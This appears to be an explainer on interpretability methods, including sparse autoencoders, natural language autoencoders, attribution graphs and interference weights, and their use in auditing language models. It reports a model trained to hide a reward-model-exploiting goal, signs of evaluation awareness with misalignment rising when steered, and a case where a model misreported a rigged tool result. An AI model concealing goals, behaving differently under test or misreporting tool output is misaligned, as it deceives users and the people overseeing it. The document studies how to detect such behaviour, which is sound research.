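An unsupervised search doesn't depend on choosing the right output to trace. A researcher can run the model on 100,000 texts and record when each feature is active. A variable that occurs in 1 text in 1,000 will turn up in about 100 of them. But it is hard to notice among the 30 million features in Haiku's largest dictionary. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours to read about them all.

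Language models can label the features, but researchers still need a way to narrow the list. Peng and colleagues describe searches for features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. Researchers can also compare two models, as OpenAI did to find the "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o.

Dictionaries are less useful once the researcher knows what to look for. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations. Peng and colleagues explain that a reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the activation it came from.

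*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, reaches a similar conclusion. It considers sparse autoencoders powerful for unsupervised discovery, but recommends building a dataset once researchers know what they want to study. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests. When Anthropic's researchers steered against the model's awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this than ordinary steering vectors.

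### Split and absorbed features

A dictionary may also represent a concept with several narrow features instead of one general feature, which is called *feature splitting*. The search for a single "say during" feature in Haiku failed for this reason. Splitting can also make a mechanism look less general in tracing than it is, because the same mechanism can appear as different features on different prompts.

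In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one's job. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that isn't active for New York or Los Angeles. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents New York as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ for "US city" and $n$ for "New York". A dictionary can rebuild this vector in two ways:

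| Features used | Activations | Penalty (sum of activations) |
|---|---|---|
| One along $u$ and one along $n$ | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| One along $(u + n)/\sqrt{2}$ | $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

Both are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. The "US city" feature then stays off for New York, even though the model still represents New York as a US city. Someone using this feature to detect US cities would miss some of the most common ones.

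A smaller dictionary may reduce splitting, but it also captures less of the model. Ameisen and colleagues think the solution will probably involve dictionaries with features at several levels of generality. Features can also vary between dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may therefore reflect that dictionary's training run more than the model.

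Even a stable, well-labelled feature shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. With millions of candidate features, researchers can't test them all by intervention. In preliminary work from May 2026, Goel and colleagues report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour, which could help researchers decide which features to test first.

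### Descriptions instead of features

*Natural language autoencoders*, which helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, avoid a fixed list of features. One copy of the model turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and another turns the description back into an activation $R(z)$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two copies together to minimise the average of

$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The first copy learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards it more for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. This reward doesn't require the descriptions to make sense to a person, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries of the text that produced each activation, then penalise the first copy for drifting too far from its starting point. The trained copies explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations. Translating the descriptions into French or paraphrasing them reduces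 this only slightly, so there is little sign that the descriptions contain a private code.

The method has found a cause that would have been hard to guess. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian to a user who mentioned vodka. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

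The descriptions also revealed a possible rhyme plan in Opus 4.6. At the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," they included "rabbit", which had also appeared in the trace of Haiku. The researchers rewrote the description to suggest a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The couplet then ended in the new rhyme about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" about equally common. This suggests that the newer model also uses information at the line break, though some steered lines were odd.

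The main weakness is that the descriptions contain false statements. On texts where the researchers could check them, claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These checks work for claims about the text, but not for claims about what the model believes.

The researchers instead tested whether signs of suspicion increased when the model had more reason to suspect a test. The descriptions suggested this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce these signs. But on a test involving blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model expressed openly. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, so this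 kind of search can also miss a variable by sampling the wrong tokens.

### The blind audit

Samuel Marks and colleagues also used the model that exploited reward models to test auditing methods. They trained it to conceal its goal and asked teams of researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. Human teams can't repeat such a test once they know the answer, so later studies gave the task to AI agents.

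In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. It often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to success. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, which may have inflated the results.

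A sparse autoencoder's success on this task may be weak evidence that it can find something new. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that earlier agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the invented documents about reward models, but failed with one trained without them. The first autoencoder may have been mainly an indirect way to search those documents.

In one experiment, agents looked for a model's hidden goal using a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on general text. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could find the goal without access to the model's training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder mainly helped agents find that connection and didn't significantly increase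 the number of habits they found.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the describer began as a copy of the audited model, so it already had some knowledge of the invented documents. A description that mentions reward models may draw on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This matters little for finding out what the model has learned, but it weakens claims about a particular activation. Second, the descriptions varied by layer. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases.

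The chocolate example also shows how tracing and search can complement each other. In a successful audit, an agent typically provoked a habit such as adding chocolate, then read the descriptions across the response and found references to known biases of reward models. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the same habit, the path from the reward-model features was weak, so an auditor who followed only the strongest edges could easily have missed the hidden goal. But suppressing those features changed the answer to "vegetables", so the weak path did affect the answer, which the descriptions alone couldn't have shown.

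### Why not read the weights directly?

Connections between features can also be read from a model's weights, which are the same on every prompt. This could avoid both choosing an output and sorting through activations, but some of the connections are *interference weights*, which do nothing useful or even make predictions worse. They arise because many features share the residual stream. For instance, if three features share two dimensions and their directions are spread as far apart as possible, each pair is 120 degrees apart. A component that reads one of them then also receives −0.5 times each of the others, whether or not that connection is useful.

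Turner and colleagues identified such weights in a small one-layer language model in August 2026. The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "ACETYLCHOLIN". But the largest direct weight from "IN", the last token of "ACETYLCHOLIN", promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who read only the weights would think this was one of the most important things the model had learned about "IN".

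To find out which weights matter, they measured each one's *effectiveness*, roughly how much it changes the model's predictions:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the logits, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability $p$. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 30%, the result on that text is ½ × 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If the token's probability is 0.01%, the result is about 0.0002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if it promotes a token that other parts of the model make very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

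Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the model's loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But writing out all the direct connections had turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million, so removing 85% still leaves roughly 50 million parameters. Turner and colleagues think a different set of basic units would help more than a better way of ranking these weights.

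Measuring effectiveness also required running the model on about 537 million tokens and checking its predictions, so researchers still have to choose which texts and effects to count. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs. On a single prompt, a connection counts only if the features at both ends are active, which removes most of the interference.

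### Using both

| | Backward tracing | Unsupervised search |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A chosen output, usually on one prompt | Activations from many texts |
| Reach | Variables that affected that output | Variables the dictionary or describer can express, whether used or not |
| Main blind spots | Unused variables, inactive features, prompts nobody traces, causes of attention | Rare, split or absorbed concepts, and layers or tokens nobody examines |
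| Evidence that comes with a find | An estimated effect on the output | Signs that the information is present |
| Human effort | Ten minutes to two hours per readable graph, plus tests | Little per candidate, but a great many candidates to sort and check |

Given the strengths of each method, it may make sense to use search to propose variables and tracing to find out what they do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to study a case in which Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The user had asked the model to use a code tool on a problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the difference.

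The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and later went back to that answer. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave the wrong report. The researchers took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive the user. When they traced the answer, they found that features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its reply, it attended more strongly to this early answer than to the tool's result.

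To look for unknown problems, an auditor could start with a large and varied set of transcripts, including ordinary ones for comparison. Themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, or are much more common in one group of transcripts, make good candidates. For each candidate, the auditor would choose an output it should affect and a similar prompt where it should have no effect. Tracing both and keeping features active on either would reveal some of the suppressed features missing from a single graph. A candidate missing from the graph may still matter through attention or an error node, so it is worth testing by intervention before discarding.

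If the variable passes those tests, the auditor can return to the larger set of texts to find where else it is active. Lindsey and colleagues learned this way that Haiku's addition features also help predict the years in journal citations. Once the concept is known, a purpose-built dataset and a simple probe may well detect it better than the dictionary used to find it.
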